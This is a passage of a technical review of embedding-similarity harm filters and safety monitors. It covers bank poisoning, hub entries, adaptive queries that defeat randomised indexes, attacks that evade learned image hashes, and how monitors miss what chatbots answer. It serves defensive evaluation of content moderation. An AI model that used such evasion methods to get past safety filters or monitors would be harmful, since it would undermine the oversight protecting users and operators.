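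The two papers disagree about whether checking for hubs within each topic helps. Habler and colleagues found that it caught all the targeted hubs that a general scan had missed. Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit across five embedding models and two collections. They suggest that the shared direction explains this, because an entry that moves closer to the queries on one topic usually moves closer to queries in general. The exception was an isolated topic with only 50 queries, where a hub could escape both kinds of check. Rare harms may well form small, isolated groups too, so a hub audit is probably least reliable for them.

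Both studies tested document search, where a hub matters because it displaces other results. The operator of a filter that uses the maximum rule can test a proposed entry more directly, by comparing it with a sample of harmless inputs and counting how many it would flag. If the entry flags none of 3,000 harmless inputs, the operator can be about 95% confident that it would flag fewer than 0.1% of similar traffic.

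### False entries in the bank

Besides crafting hubs, an adversary can damage a bank by adding false or mislabelled examples. This is easier if the operator accepts entries from user reports, shared lists or an automatic pipeline.

The damage from false entries depends on the scoring rule. With the maximum rule, exact search and only examples labelled harmful in the reference set, a false entry, like a hub, causes misses only if its false alarms lead the operator to raise the threshold.

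Filters that use voting are more exposed to tampering, especially when the harm is rare. Suppose a filter takes the majority of the five nearest entries, and a rare type of harmful input has three harmful neighbours and two harmless ones. If someone relabels one harmful neighbour as harmless, the input passes by three votes to two. A common type with five harmful neighbours would still be flagged, by four votes to one. Rare harms are also easier to hide from filters that compare inputs with the centre of a group. Adding one false entry to a group of 9 moves its centre a tenth of the way towards that entry, compared with a thousandth of the way for a group of 999.

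Geometry alone doesn't always distinguish a false entry from an unusual but genuine one, so it helps to know who submitted it. But Pathak and Sharma calculated that an operator who rejected every document from an untrusted source would need to already trust at least 99% of harmless sources to keep false rejections to 1%. Checking the source of only suspicious-looking entries would be more practical, though they didn't test this combination.

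An adversary can also choose entries that make the search itself fail. Loh and Lee tested this on artificial data, with a permitted failure rate of 5%. When they inserted vectors chosen with knowledge of their index's secret rotation, 67 of 68 queries failed. When they evaluated the same insertions under 24 fresh rotations, the average failure rate was 0.5%.

### When inputs depend on earlier answers

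An adversary who can't see the rotation may still learn about an index from its answers. This matters for search guarantees that, like Loh and Lee's, cover only inputs chosen independently of the index's hidden random choices. Suppose an index picks one of 1,000 settings at random, and each setting fails on a different input out of 1,000. An input chosen in advance has a 0.1% chance of failing, but a user who can infer the setting from earlier answers can choose the input that fails. The guarantee is still true, but it doesn't cover this user, whose choice of input depends on the setting.

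Locality-sensitive hashing, a classic search method, uses random functions that tend to put similar items in the same bucket, and compares an input only with entries that share a bucket with it. If the search misses a match with probability δ, an adversary sending random inputs needs on the order of 1/δ attempts to find a miss. Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024) proved in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* that an adversary who can base each input on previous answers can find one in a number of attempts proportional to log(1/δ), apart from a factor that depends on the distances involved. If the operator lowers δ from one in a thousand to one in a million, random guessing takes 1,000 times as many attempts, but the bound for adaptive inputs only doubles.

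The proof requires an isolated entry, one for which every other entry is at least twice as far away as the greatest distance at which the search may return a match. This is a concern for rare harms because a lone example is much more likely to be isolated than one of many variants. But real data were less vulnerable than the theorem might suggest. On most of the datasets Kapralov and colleagues tested, adaptive inputs reliably produced an empty result only at distances well beyond the range the guarantee covers. Their study also covered only bit strings and one kind of index. Graph indexes such as HNSW have no comparable guarantee.

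Later theory supports the general point. *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* (2026) proves that a standard method for finding the most distant entry also fails against adaptive queries, and presents a replacement that withstands them.

For nearest-neighbour search, Andoni, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, worked out several defences and their costs:

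- The index can return a randomly chosen valid match, so that its answers reveal nothing about its internal randomness. This is slow when there are many entries just outside the matching distance.
- The operator can keep many copies of the index and add noise when combining their answers. The number of copies grows with the square root of the number of queries, so a million queries would need on the order of 1,000 copies.
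- The index can be built to answer every possible query correctly with high probability. Memory then grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, which is expensive for embeddings with 768 or more.

These are mathematical results about how resource requirements grow, not measurements on a working system. But Andoni and colleagues explain why search is harder to protect than a yes-or-no question. Noise can disguise a yes-or-no answer, but a search has to return an actual entry, which may reveal a lot. A filter only needs the yes or no, so it makes sense for an operator to show users the decision and keep the score and the matched example private.

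Exact search avoids the problem because it makes no random choices that an adversary could discover, which is another reason to use it for a small bank of rare examples.

The operator of a randomised index can redraw its random choices on a fixed schedule, which makes anything users have learned about the old choices useless. For Loh and Lee's index, this means re-encoding every vector. The new choices must also be unpredictable, because someone who knows the random number generator's seed can work out future rotations as well as the current one.

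Rebuilding the index, however, doesn't move the regions around the stored examples where the filter flags inputs. An input that scores 0.84 against a threshold of 0.85 passes both before and after. These regions fill very little of the space, and a user who can see the filter's decisions learns whether each input fell inside one. This is true even with exact search and no compression.

Limiting repeated attempts reduces how much a user can learn about the filter. The theory supports such limits only indirectly, and none of these papers tests one on a working filter. A user who adapts each input to earlier results can need very few attempts, so a generous daily limit may stop little more than random guessing, and a determined user can open more accounts. Watching for a series of similar inputs that score just below the threshold might be more useful, and the filter already computes the embeddings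 and scores this requires.

### Hashes that resist deliberate changes

An adversary can make small changes to a known image so that its hash no longer matches. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this by training the hash model on such altered images, so that it gives them nearly the same hash as the originals. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained a 96-bit hash called DinoHash this way in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*. They wrote that adversarial training alone makes deliberate evasion extremely difficult, even for someone with full access to the model.

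Later tests don't support this. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on eight learned hashes, including DINOHash, from the same line of work, and two others trained for robustness. Attackers with full knowledge of the system evaded DINOHash every time and the other two about 94% and 95% of the time. The tests were severe, since some of the permitted changes were large enough to visibly damage the picture.

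Sun and colleagues propose two additions that leave the hash model as it is. The first, smoothing, compares the two images many times with random noise added to both, and takes the majority decision. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy comparisons match, no change to the uploaded image smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the decision. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so p = 0.99 gives a radius of 2.33σ and p = 0.60 only 0.25σ. In practice p is a cautious estimate from a limited number of comparisons, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It covers much smaller changes than the hashes usually withstood in the tests, and it doesn't cover cropping or rotation.

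The second addition, hardening, slightly alters the original picture before publication so that later copies are harder to disguise. The table shows how often attackers succeeded, averaged over the eight hashes.

| Defence | Attacker with full knowledge | Attacker without access to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% |

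The results in the bottom row are impressive, but they depend on hardening, which a harm filter can rarely use because nobody can harden an abusive picture that is already in circulation. The middle row is therefore the relevant one. The averages also include a hash that matched every pair of unrelated images in the test, so its resistance to evasion is worthless. Excluding that hash, fully informed attackers succeed against the combined defence 13.5% of the time.

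The combined defence also made some hashes worse at recognising ordinary edits. The copy-detection embedding SSCD missed 0.5% of pictures after changes such as compression, cropping and rotation before the two additions, and 23.6% with both. Most people who repost a picture probably crop it or take a screenshot rather than compute an alteration to evade matching, so an operator could lose more matches than it gains.

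Singhi and colleagues also encrypt the stored hashes and compare them without decrypting them, so no single party can read the bank. Encryption makes it harder to craft a harmless picture that matches a stored hash and causes false alarms. It doesn't hide the outcome of each comparison, so it gives less protection against someone who keeps trying altered versions of a harmful picture.

None of these defences removes every weakness of a similarity filter, and a second filter using the same embedding model would mostly have the same shared direction and hubs. A monitor that doesn't look up stored examples is more likely to fail on different inputs. In the system Singhi and colleagues describe, a trained classifier checks whether a picture is AI-generated when its hash has no match. They added the classifier for pictures that nobody had registered, but an altered copy that escapes the hash would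 also have to get past it.

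## How can recall on rare cases be measured?

Suppose a platform screens 10 million inputs, 100 of which are harmful, and its filter has a detection recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The filter flags 80 harmful inputs and about 10,000 harmless ones, a precision of 0.8%. The operator can measure precision by checking a sample of the flags. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the 20 harmful inputs that the filter missed, which are among nearly 10 million unflagged inputs that nobody has looked at.

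### How many cases are enough?

To estimate a recall of R to within d either way, at 95% confidence, the operator needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,R(1-R)}{d^2}$$

harmful cases. For a recall of 0.8 and a margin of 5 points, that is 246. With one harmful input in 100,000, a random sample would have to contain about 25 million inputs, which is two and a half times the platform's traffic in this example. If a rare kind of harm makes up 2% of harmful inputs, the sample would still include only about five cases of it.

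Small samples leave a wide range of possible values.

| Harmful cases caught | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77–82% |

A perfect score also leaves doubt about the true miss rate. If that rate is m, the chance of no misses among n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is approximately 3/n. For example, a filter that catches all 30 test cases of some kind may still miss 10% of that kind.

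Automatic labelling makes very large samples affordable. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest in which a language model labels over a million items a day, at about 95% less than the cost of human review. At that pace, 25 million inputs would take under a month. The trouble is that the labelling model also makes mistakes. If it recognises a share r of harmful inputs and wrongly labels a share f of harmless ones as harmful, then at a true base rate θ it measures

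$$\theta_L=r\theta+f(1-\theta)$$

Dobi and colleagues point out that when 0.1% of inputs are harmful and a labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the items it labels harmful are harmless. If only one input in 100,000 were harmful, the same labeller would produce about 25,000 false cases and fewer than 250 real ones from 25 million inputs.

In principle, the operator can correct the estimate by solving the equation for θ, but if the assumed value of f is off by just 0.001 percentage points, the error is as large as the base rate. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for pregnancies in police reports of car crashes, avoids this problem by applying the correction only to reports picked out by a text-pattern search. Of those reports, 78% were real cases, which makes the correction stable, but the search's recall then needs a separate estimate.

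### Sampling just below the threshold

The operator can save labels by sampling more densely where misses are likely, and then giving each labelled input a weight equal to 1 divided by its chance of selection. If w is the weight, y is 1 for a harmful input and 0 otherwise, and z is 1 for a flagged input and 0 otherwise, estimated recall is

$$\hat R=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i\,z_i}{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}$$

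The next table applies this to the platform above, with invented scores.

| Similarity score | Inputs | Harmful | Inputs labelled | Harmful inputs found | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or higher (flagged) | about 10,000 | 80 | all | 80 | 1 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 90,000 | 12 | 30,000 | 4 | 3 |
| Below 0.70 | 9.9 million | 8 | 9,900 | 0 | 1,000 |

With about 50,000 labels instead of 25 million, the operator estimates recall at 80/(80 + 12), or 87%, when the true figure is 80%. The sample from the bottom row had less than a 1% chance of including a harmful input. If it had included one, that input would have counted as 1,000 and the estimate would have dropped to 7%. The weighted count of harmful inputs is right on average over many samples, but a single estimate of recall will usually be somewhat too high and occasionally far too low.

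By the 3/n rule, finding nothing harmful among 9,900 inputs from the bottom row is compatible with up to 3,000 harmful ones in the whole group, which would put recall below 3%. Sampling near the threshold therefore measures near misses well but gives almost no information about inputs unlike anything in the bank, which include many rare cases.

A risk score from a different model can help if it ranks some of those distant misses highly. Pinterest samples items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from its safety models. For three kinds of violation, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times. But relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times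 as wide as using it unchanged, because sampling then depended too heavily on a few items with enormous weights.

Grouping items before sampling makes the recall estimate more stable. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated this by drawing 60 items from each of ten groups and reweighting them, which reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined grouping with score-based sampling to estimate how often classifiers make errors. On an image dataset where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, their method with 100 labels was as precise as random sampling with about 900 labels. On a breast cancer dataset where the scores predicted errors poorly, sampling by score alone did slightly worse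 than random sampling, but the combination did better.

The tasks that showed these gains had far more positives or errors than one in 100,000. The estimates also require every possible miss to have some chance of being selected for labeling. An operator who labels only inputs that score just below the threshold will overestimate recall, however many they label.

### Using cases already known to be harmful

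Planting known harmful inputs avoids the base-rate problem because the operator can collect enough of them to get a sufficiently narrow confidence interval. Sending them through the live system also tests steps such as chunking and truncation. However, planted cases include only what the testers thought of or could find. If the cases are variants of entries in the bank, as in ActiveFence's main test, the results show how well the filter recognises variants.

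Test sets built from documented incidents depend less on the testers' imagination. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 700 reported incidents with AI chatbots and found 68 harmful conversations with enough evidence to use. They wrote a safe version of each and ran both sets through the moderation systems of the time. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety flagged 33 of the 68 harmful conversations, or 49%, with a 95% interval of 37% to 60%. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 8, and none of the 68 safe ones. By the 3/n rule, its false positive rate could still be as high as 4.4%, which would mean 440,000 false alarms in 10 million inputs.

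Le Jeune and colleagues caution that the set is too small to be a quantitative benchmark and omits incidents that companies kept private. Over a third of the incidents they reviewed involved misinformation, which many moderation systems aren't built to detect. The results also show why a report should print its counts. The paper gives LLM Guard, an open-source tool, a false positive rate of 40%, but it calculates this by dividing the tool's 35 false alarms by all 87 of its flags. A false positive rate should be divided by the number of safe conversations, which was 68, and that gives 51%.

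Recall measured on planted cases can be misleading, even with a large set, if the chatbot would have refused most of them anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors and found that each caught a larger share of the requests the chatbot refused than of those it answered. It makes sense to report recall separately on the requests the chatbot answers, since those are the ones where a miss does damage.

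The operator can imitate a new kind of harm by removing every example of one category, such as extortion, from the bank. They then reset the threshold to give the same false positive rate as before and measure recall on the removed examples. Repeating this for each category shows how much the filter catches before anyone has added a relevant example.

This test is still likely to overestimate recall on new harms. Categories overlap, so fraud examples left in the bank may catch some of the withheld extortion examples. If the operator fine-tuned the embedding model on harm labels, the withheld category must also be excluded from that training. And a category that people have already named and collected may be less unusual than the next one to appear.

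*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) trained its safety classifiers without two entire benchmarks, then tested the classifiers on 42,899 items from those benchmarks and reported the miss rate separately. This is a good test of how the classifiers handle unfamiliar sources and wording, but it may not test unfamiliar kinds of harm, because a new benchmark can contain familiar ones.

### Finding misses with another detector

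A second detector can find some of the harmful inputs that the filter missed. If the second detector finds b harmful inputs and the filter flagged m of them, the filter's estimated recall is m/b. This estimate is correct if the two detectors miss inputs independently, but both tend to miss the unusual ones, so it is likely to be too high.

Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful inputs are common kinds and 20 are rare. The filter catches 90% of the common ones and 40% of the rare ones, or 80 in all. The second detector catches 70% and 10%, or 58 in all. Even if their misses are independent within each group, the filter will also have flagged about 51 of those 58, so its estimated recall is 88% when its true recall is 80%. The second detector found only two rare cases, which provide almost no information about the filter's recall on rare cases.

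Karne's results suggest that this bias is common. Of the 21 pairs of the seven monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent. A second detector is still useful for finding new examples for the bank, but the recall estimate it gives is probably too high.

User reports have a similar weakness. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and how often users saw violating content. Some people don't report content they went looking for, and rare categories produce too few reports for reliable statistics. In a private chat, the person who typed a harmful prompt may be the only one who could report it.

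### An audit of duplicate medical images

A November 2026 audit shows how much these measurements can differ for one system. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, searched for duplicates among 565,000 three-dimensional medical images from 1,034 public datasets. They gave each image a 4,096-bit perceptual hash and counted two images as duplicates if their hashes differed in at most 100 bits. They then checked 5,000 pairs by hand, each made up of an image and the closest candidate the search returned.

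| Hash distance | Pairs checked | Actual duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 bits (flagged) | 1,000 | 989 (99%) |
| Over 100 bits (not flagged) | 4,000 | 974 (24%) |

Almost all the flagged pairs were duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the sampled pairs beyond the threshold. Of the 1,963 duplicates in the samples, 989 (50%) were flagged. Kirchhoff and colleagues warn against treating this share as the method's recall because they sampled flagged and unflagged pairs separately, without regard to how common each group was.

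A separate random sample of 50,000 images allows a rough correction. About 11% of them had a match in another dataset within 100 bits. If the hand-checked pairs are typical of their groups, the method would detect about 110 duplicates and miss about 216 among 1,000 images, a recall of around a third. This only roughly indicates how much the weights matter, because the two samples may not cover exactly the same kinds of pairs.

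Other methods provide an independent check on recall. The standard hash found 56,051 duplicate pairs, and adapted versions of the algorithm and manual tracing found another 62,436. The standard hash therefore found at most 47% of all duplicate pairs, since some may remain undiscovered.

Missed duplicates became less common as distance increased. Of the checked pairs more than 200 bits apart, 14% were duplicates, compared with 8% of those more than 300 bits apart. Dense sampling just beyond the threshold would have worked fairly well here. The result also depends on what counts as a duplicate. Many missed pairs were different reconstructions of one scan, or scans taken at different stages after an injection of contrast dye, and a stricter definition would exclude them.

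Kirchhoff and colleagues also made altered copies of 883 CT scans. When they limited the range of brightness values, 96% of the copies stayed within 100 bits of the original, but only 9% did when they trimmed two voxels (three-dimensional pixels) from each side. Testing with only the first kind of copy would have made the method look nearly perfect.

In the audit, 136 of the 253 datasets (counting one large repository as a single dataset) shared at least some images with another. If public collections of harmful content overlap in the same way, an operator needs to remove duplicates between the bank and the withheld test set before trusting the measured recall.

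### Which stage lost the match?

An operator can't tell from a recall figure whether to add examples, change the index or store longer vectors. Kirchhoff and colleagues ruled out approximate search as the main cause of their misses by repeating the search exhaustively. Among the sampled images with a match within 100 bits, the approximate search had found the closest match for 5,539 of 5,552, or 99.8%. Nearly all the misses therefore came from the hash and its threshold.

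The operator of a harm filter can do the same by running one set of test cases three times with the same bank and threshold. The first run uses exact search and full vectors, the second adds the index, and the third adds compression. These figures for 300 rare cases are invented.

| Run | Flagged | Lost since the previous run | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search, full vectors | 150 | – | – |
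| Approximate search, full vectors | 138 | 12 | 0 |
| Approximate search, compressed vectors | 135 | 8 | 5 |

The runs provide estimates of the three factors in the earlier breakdown of recall. The operator should compare the runs case by case, because the total can conceal lost detections when other cases are newly detected. Here, compression lost eight detections but gained five, so the total fell by only three. The operator should also measure the false positive rate in every run.

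The 150 cases missed in the first run need to be checked against the bank. If the bank has no example of the same kind, the remedy is to add some. If it has one but the score is too low, the problem is the embedding model or the threshold, and a better index won't help.

The important figure for the index is how many cases lost every match that would have flagged them. Average search recall can hide these losses, and Robustness-δ@K shows them better. In the table, the index lost 12 of the 150 cases, or 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%. A randomised index may also find a case's only match in one build and miss it in the next, so it's worth testing several builds.

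### What should a report contain?

A report on a filter should give recall for each category of harm at a stated false positive rate, with the number of cases and a confidence interval. It should also name the category with the lowest recall, because an average can hide it. *SafeVision* (2025) introduced an image classifier with an average accuracy of 92% that caught only 57% of hateful images. GPT-4o had a lower average accuracy, 83%, but caught 65% of them.

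*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) shows why systems must be compared at the same false positive rate. On harmful requests, its classifier had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 88.8%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, had 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, the classifier caught 78.6% of harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores clustered near 0 and 1, so a threshold strict enough to meet the limit also missed many harmful requests.

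Ovalle and colleagues also report results for each of 14 categories. Their classifier caught 61.1% of requests about chemical weapons, while the best other model caught 65.6%. With 246 test cases in that category, each figure would be uncertain by about 6 points, so the 4.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. A 5% limit on false alarms is also too loose for very rare harms, since it would allow 500,000 false alarms in the 10 million inputs above.

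Karne used a stricter limit of 1%, set on 10,000 harmless prompts, and gave 95% intervals. One of the monitors, which resembles a centre filter, uses cosine similarity to compare the chatbot's internal activations with their averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. On one version of the test set, its AUROC was 0.83, but it caught only 24% of the harmful requests that the chatbot answered. Another monitor had a higher AUROC, 0.92, but caught only 22%. On a different version, the chatbot answered only 12 requests, which is too few to conclude much. One monitor caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 5.0.

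Measuring recall under a strict limit on false positives requires many harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. With 10,000 harmless prompts, a threshold set at a false positive rate of 0.1% depends on just ten of them. At a rate of 0.001%, the operator would need a million harmless prompts to have ten above the threshold, and the filter would still produce about 100 false alarms in 10 million inputs.

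The worst category's score is also partly due to chance. If a filter had a true recall of 80% in each of 14 categories, and the operator tested 50 cases in each, the lowest measured recall would typically be around 70%. Testing new cases from the worst category would show whether the filter is really weaker there.

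## How do these filters compare with trained classifiers?

Trained classifiers can flag a harmful input that resembles no stored example, because they don't look up stored examples, but similarity filters are quicker to update. In published tests, which system performed better has depended largely on whether both had examples of the harm being tested.

### How classifiers decide

The simplest kind is a small classifier that takes embeddings as its input. The operator leaves the embedding model unchanged, or "frozen", and trains only the classifier. Logistic regression, for example, learns a vector of weights w and a constant b, and gives an input x the score

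$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

The classifier flags the input if p reaches a threshold. The boundary between flagged and unflagged inputs is flat, so the classifier flags everything on the harmful side, however far it lies from the training examples.

A classifier can catch isolated harmful cases, but only if they share something with the harms in its training data. Suppose w has length 10, b is −2 and the classifier's threshold is 0.5. An unfamiliar harmful input has a similarity of 0.55 to the nearest stored attack, so a similarity filter with a threshold of 0.80 lets it through. If the input's cosine similarity to w is 0.35, then w·x + b is 1.5, p is 0.82, and the classifier flags it. If the cosine similarity to w is only 0.10, p is 0.27 and the classifier misses it too.

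Once someone discovers the missed input, the similarity filter has the advantage, because it can catch that input and its close variants as soon as the input is added to the bank. A trained classifier's weights, w, would barely change if the same input were added to a training set with 13,000 harmful examples.

A fine-tuned safety model is a language model trained further on labelled examples to classify inputs directly. Recall varies widely among these models. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) compares several on XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts. It reports recall of 77.5% for Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter safety model, and 95.5% for its own model.

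Anthropic protects its chatbot Claude with fine-tuned models that it trains on synthetic examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how developers generate these examples from written lists of harmful and harmless topics. The harmless examples teach the classifier what not to block. In early experiments, false positives fell when developers retrained the classifier with more of the harmless topics that a previous version had wrongly blocked.

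That first system used about 23% more compute and refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that flags 0.05%. *Exstill* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate of the extra compute, roughly 1%. These figures show that classifiers can run with little extra compute and rarely disrupt ordinary users, but they don't measure recall on harmful requests in real traffic.

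A general-purpose language model can also act as a monitor if the operator gives it a written policy and asks for a verdict. This is usually the most expensive option. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the chatbot could double the cost. OpenAI has a monitor of this kind, called Safety Reasoner. According to *Exstill*, it is slow enough that OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what the monitor assesses.

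A probe is a small classifier that reads a chatbot's activations, the numbers the chatbot computes internally as it processes a prompt. The chatbot produces these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. A basic linear probe scores each of a prompt's n tokens and takes the average:

$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j$$

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes, which are classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written detection prompt, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

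Probes trained on short prompts did much worse on long ones, partly because averaging dilutes a short harmful passage. For example, if 50 tokens of a 5,000-token prompt score 4 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.95. Kramár and colleagues got better results by taking the highest token score, which would be 4 here, or the highest average over ten neighbouring tokens. Embeddings of long texts dilute short passages in the same way, and splitting the text into chunks is a similar remedy.

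### When a new harm appears

To cover a new harm, the operator of a similarity filter needs a few examples of it. With a language model that follows a written policy, adding a paragraph to the policy may be enough, though the operator still has to test the change. Rewording the prompt doesn't always help. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other detection prompts and saw no significant improvement.

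Fine-tuning takes more work. To train a detector of prompt injection (text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions), *Fence* (2026) generated 500 synthetic attacks from a written definition, half of them specific to the detector's intended use. Synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real cases, but the definition and the model that generates the examples limit their variety. A harm that nobody has thought to describe will be missing from both the training data and the bank.

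A probe needs labelled examples too, though training it is quick because the chatbot processes each example only once. The operator has to retrain the probe after replacing the chatbot, since activations differ between models. A bank of ordinary embeddings doesn't depend on the chatbot.

These filters can be much faster to set up than trained classifiers. kNNGuard (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) stores a language model's activations for a bank of labelled prompts and compares new prompts with them. Mindgard, the security company that developed the filter with Lancaster University, reports in its summary, *kNNGuard* (2026), that processing 13,854 prompts for the bank took 6.89 minutes, while fine-tuning the same model took 6.97 hours. The recommended bank of 100 prompts took about 8 seconds. These times exclude finding the examples, checking their labels and testing the result, which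 may take longer than the computing.

### TikTok's test on new trends

Liang and colleagues compared TikTok's similarity filter with a classifier on 25 emerging trends, each with between 200 and 20,000 harmful videos. They mixed these with randomly chosen other videos, at ratios from 1 to 50 other videos per harmful one. The bank held a random 5% of each trend's videos as examples, from about 10 for the smallest trend to about 1,000 for the largest. The filter scored each video with the maximum rule.

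One measure is PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about equal to the fraction of test videos that are harmful.

| System | PR-AUC | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Similarity filter, images only | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Similarity filter, images and text | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.95 |

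Adding examples helped until they made up about 10% of a trend, after which the gains were small. On TikTok itself, staff checked three trends by hand. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Trend | Videos | Caught by the filter | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 138 (97.9%) | 3 (2.1%) |
| 2 | 120 | 115 (95.8%) | 2 (1.7%) |
| 3 | 225 | 225 (100%) | 2 (0.9%) |

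Liang and colleagues also report that adding the filter increased total moderation actions by 10.3%. The filter could handle a new trend within a day, while updating the classifier took five days on average. The cost of dealing with trends fell by over 80%.

This is strong evidence that a similarity filter is useful in the days before a classifier is trained on a new trend. But the filter had between 10 and 1,000 examples of each trend, while the classifier had none. The study doesn't show how well a small classifier would have done if TikTok had trained it on the same examples, using the same embeddings.

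The classifier's AUROC of 0.85 also suggests that its scores partly distinguished the trends' videos from others, but most of the trends' videos still scored below the platform's threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, probably with many more false alarms.

The result doesn't carry over to isolated cases either. Videos in a trend tend to form dense clusters in the embedding space, and TikTok uses a clustering algorithm to find good examples for its bank. A harmful video that resembles no others belongs to no cluster, so the bank would have no example of it. The random comparison videos were also easier to tell apart from the harmful ones than harmless videos about the same subject would have been.

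Both systems missed at least three videos in trend 2, so someone must have found them another way. The paper doesn't explain how, and any videos that nobody found would lower the true recall of both systems.

TikTok calls its approach "train-free", which is true only of adding a trend. The embedding models learned from 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed labels, over 20 days on 32 graphics processors. For each video i, training reduced the loss

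$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

where z is a video's embedding, P(i) is the set of other videos in the batch with the same label, and τ sets how strongly the closest videos count. The loss falls when videos with the same label move together and the rest move apart.

An operator using general-purpose embeddings is unlikely to do as well. On four moderation tasks, Liang and colleagues found that 69% to 89% of the top 200 results were relevant with their training method. With CLIP, a widely used way of training embeddings on images and text, 9% to 56% were relevant on the same data.

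### When both have the same labels

A comparison is fairer if the classifier is trained on the same prompts that the similarity filter stores. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) ran an early comparison of this kind at NVIDIA, reported in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*. They collected 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks, and set aside 20% for testing. One detector gave each prompt the label of its nearest stored neighbour. Another was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

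| Detector | Embedding model | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | NV-Embed | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Neural network | NV-Embed | 13.1% | 2.4% |
| Random forest | Snowflake | 21.9% | 0.9% |

The nearest-neighbour lookup missed fewer jailbreaks than the forest but raised more false alarms. The two also used different embedding models. A neural network and the lookup performed almost equally well when they used the same embeddings. However, the lookup's reported F1 score equals its average from an earlier cross-validation, so its figures may come from different test prompts than the network's, which would make this comparison inexact.

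The forest's miss rate on two outside datasets was 81% on ToxicChat and 4% on JailbreakHub. Galinkin and Sablotny consider JailbreakHub more realistic, but they cite the same paper as the source of JailbreakHub and of most of their training prompts, so the 81% is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks. A forest with different embeddings missed only 30% on ToxicChat, but it flagged 4.6% of harmless prompts instead of 0.2%. Galinkin and Sablotny didn't test the lookup on either dataset. Recall for Alanova and colleagues' similarity filter varied just as widely, from 3% to 92% in English, so poor transfer to new data isn't limited to one design.

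*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) compared seven classifiers, all using the same 384-dimensional embeddings and 26,000 training prompts. One classified each prompt by a vote among its five nearest neighbours.

| Method | Recall | Precision | AUROC | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.9% | 95.2% | 0.990 | 70 ms |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 0.984 | 53 ms |
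| Five nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 96.3% | 0.969 | 89 ms |

The nearest-neighbour vote missed 14% of harmful prompts, more than three times as many as the boosted trees. Part of the gap comes from the threshold of 0.25 that all the methods used. If five neighbours have equal votes, a prompt needs at least two harmful neighbours to reach it. The vote also raised fewer false alarms, but its AUROC was the lowest of the seven methods, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap.

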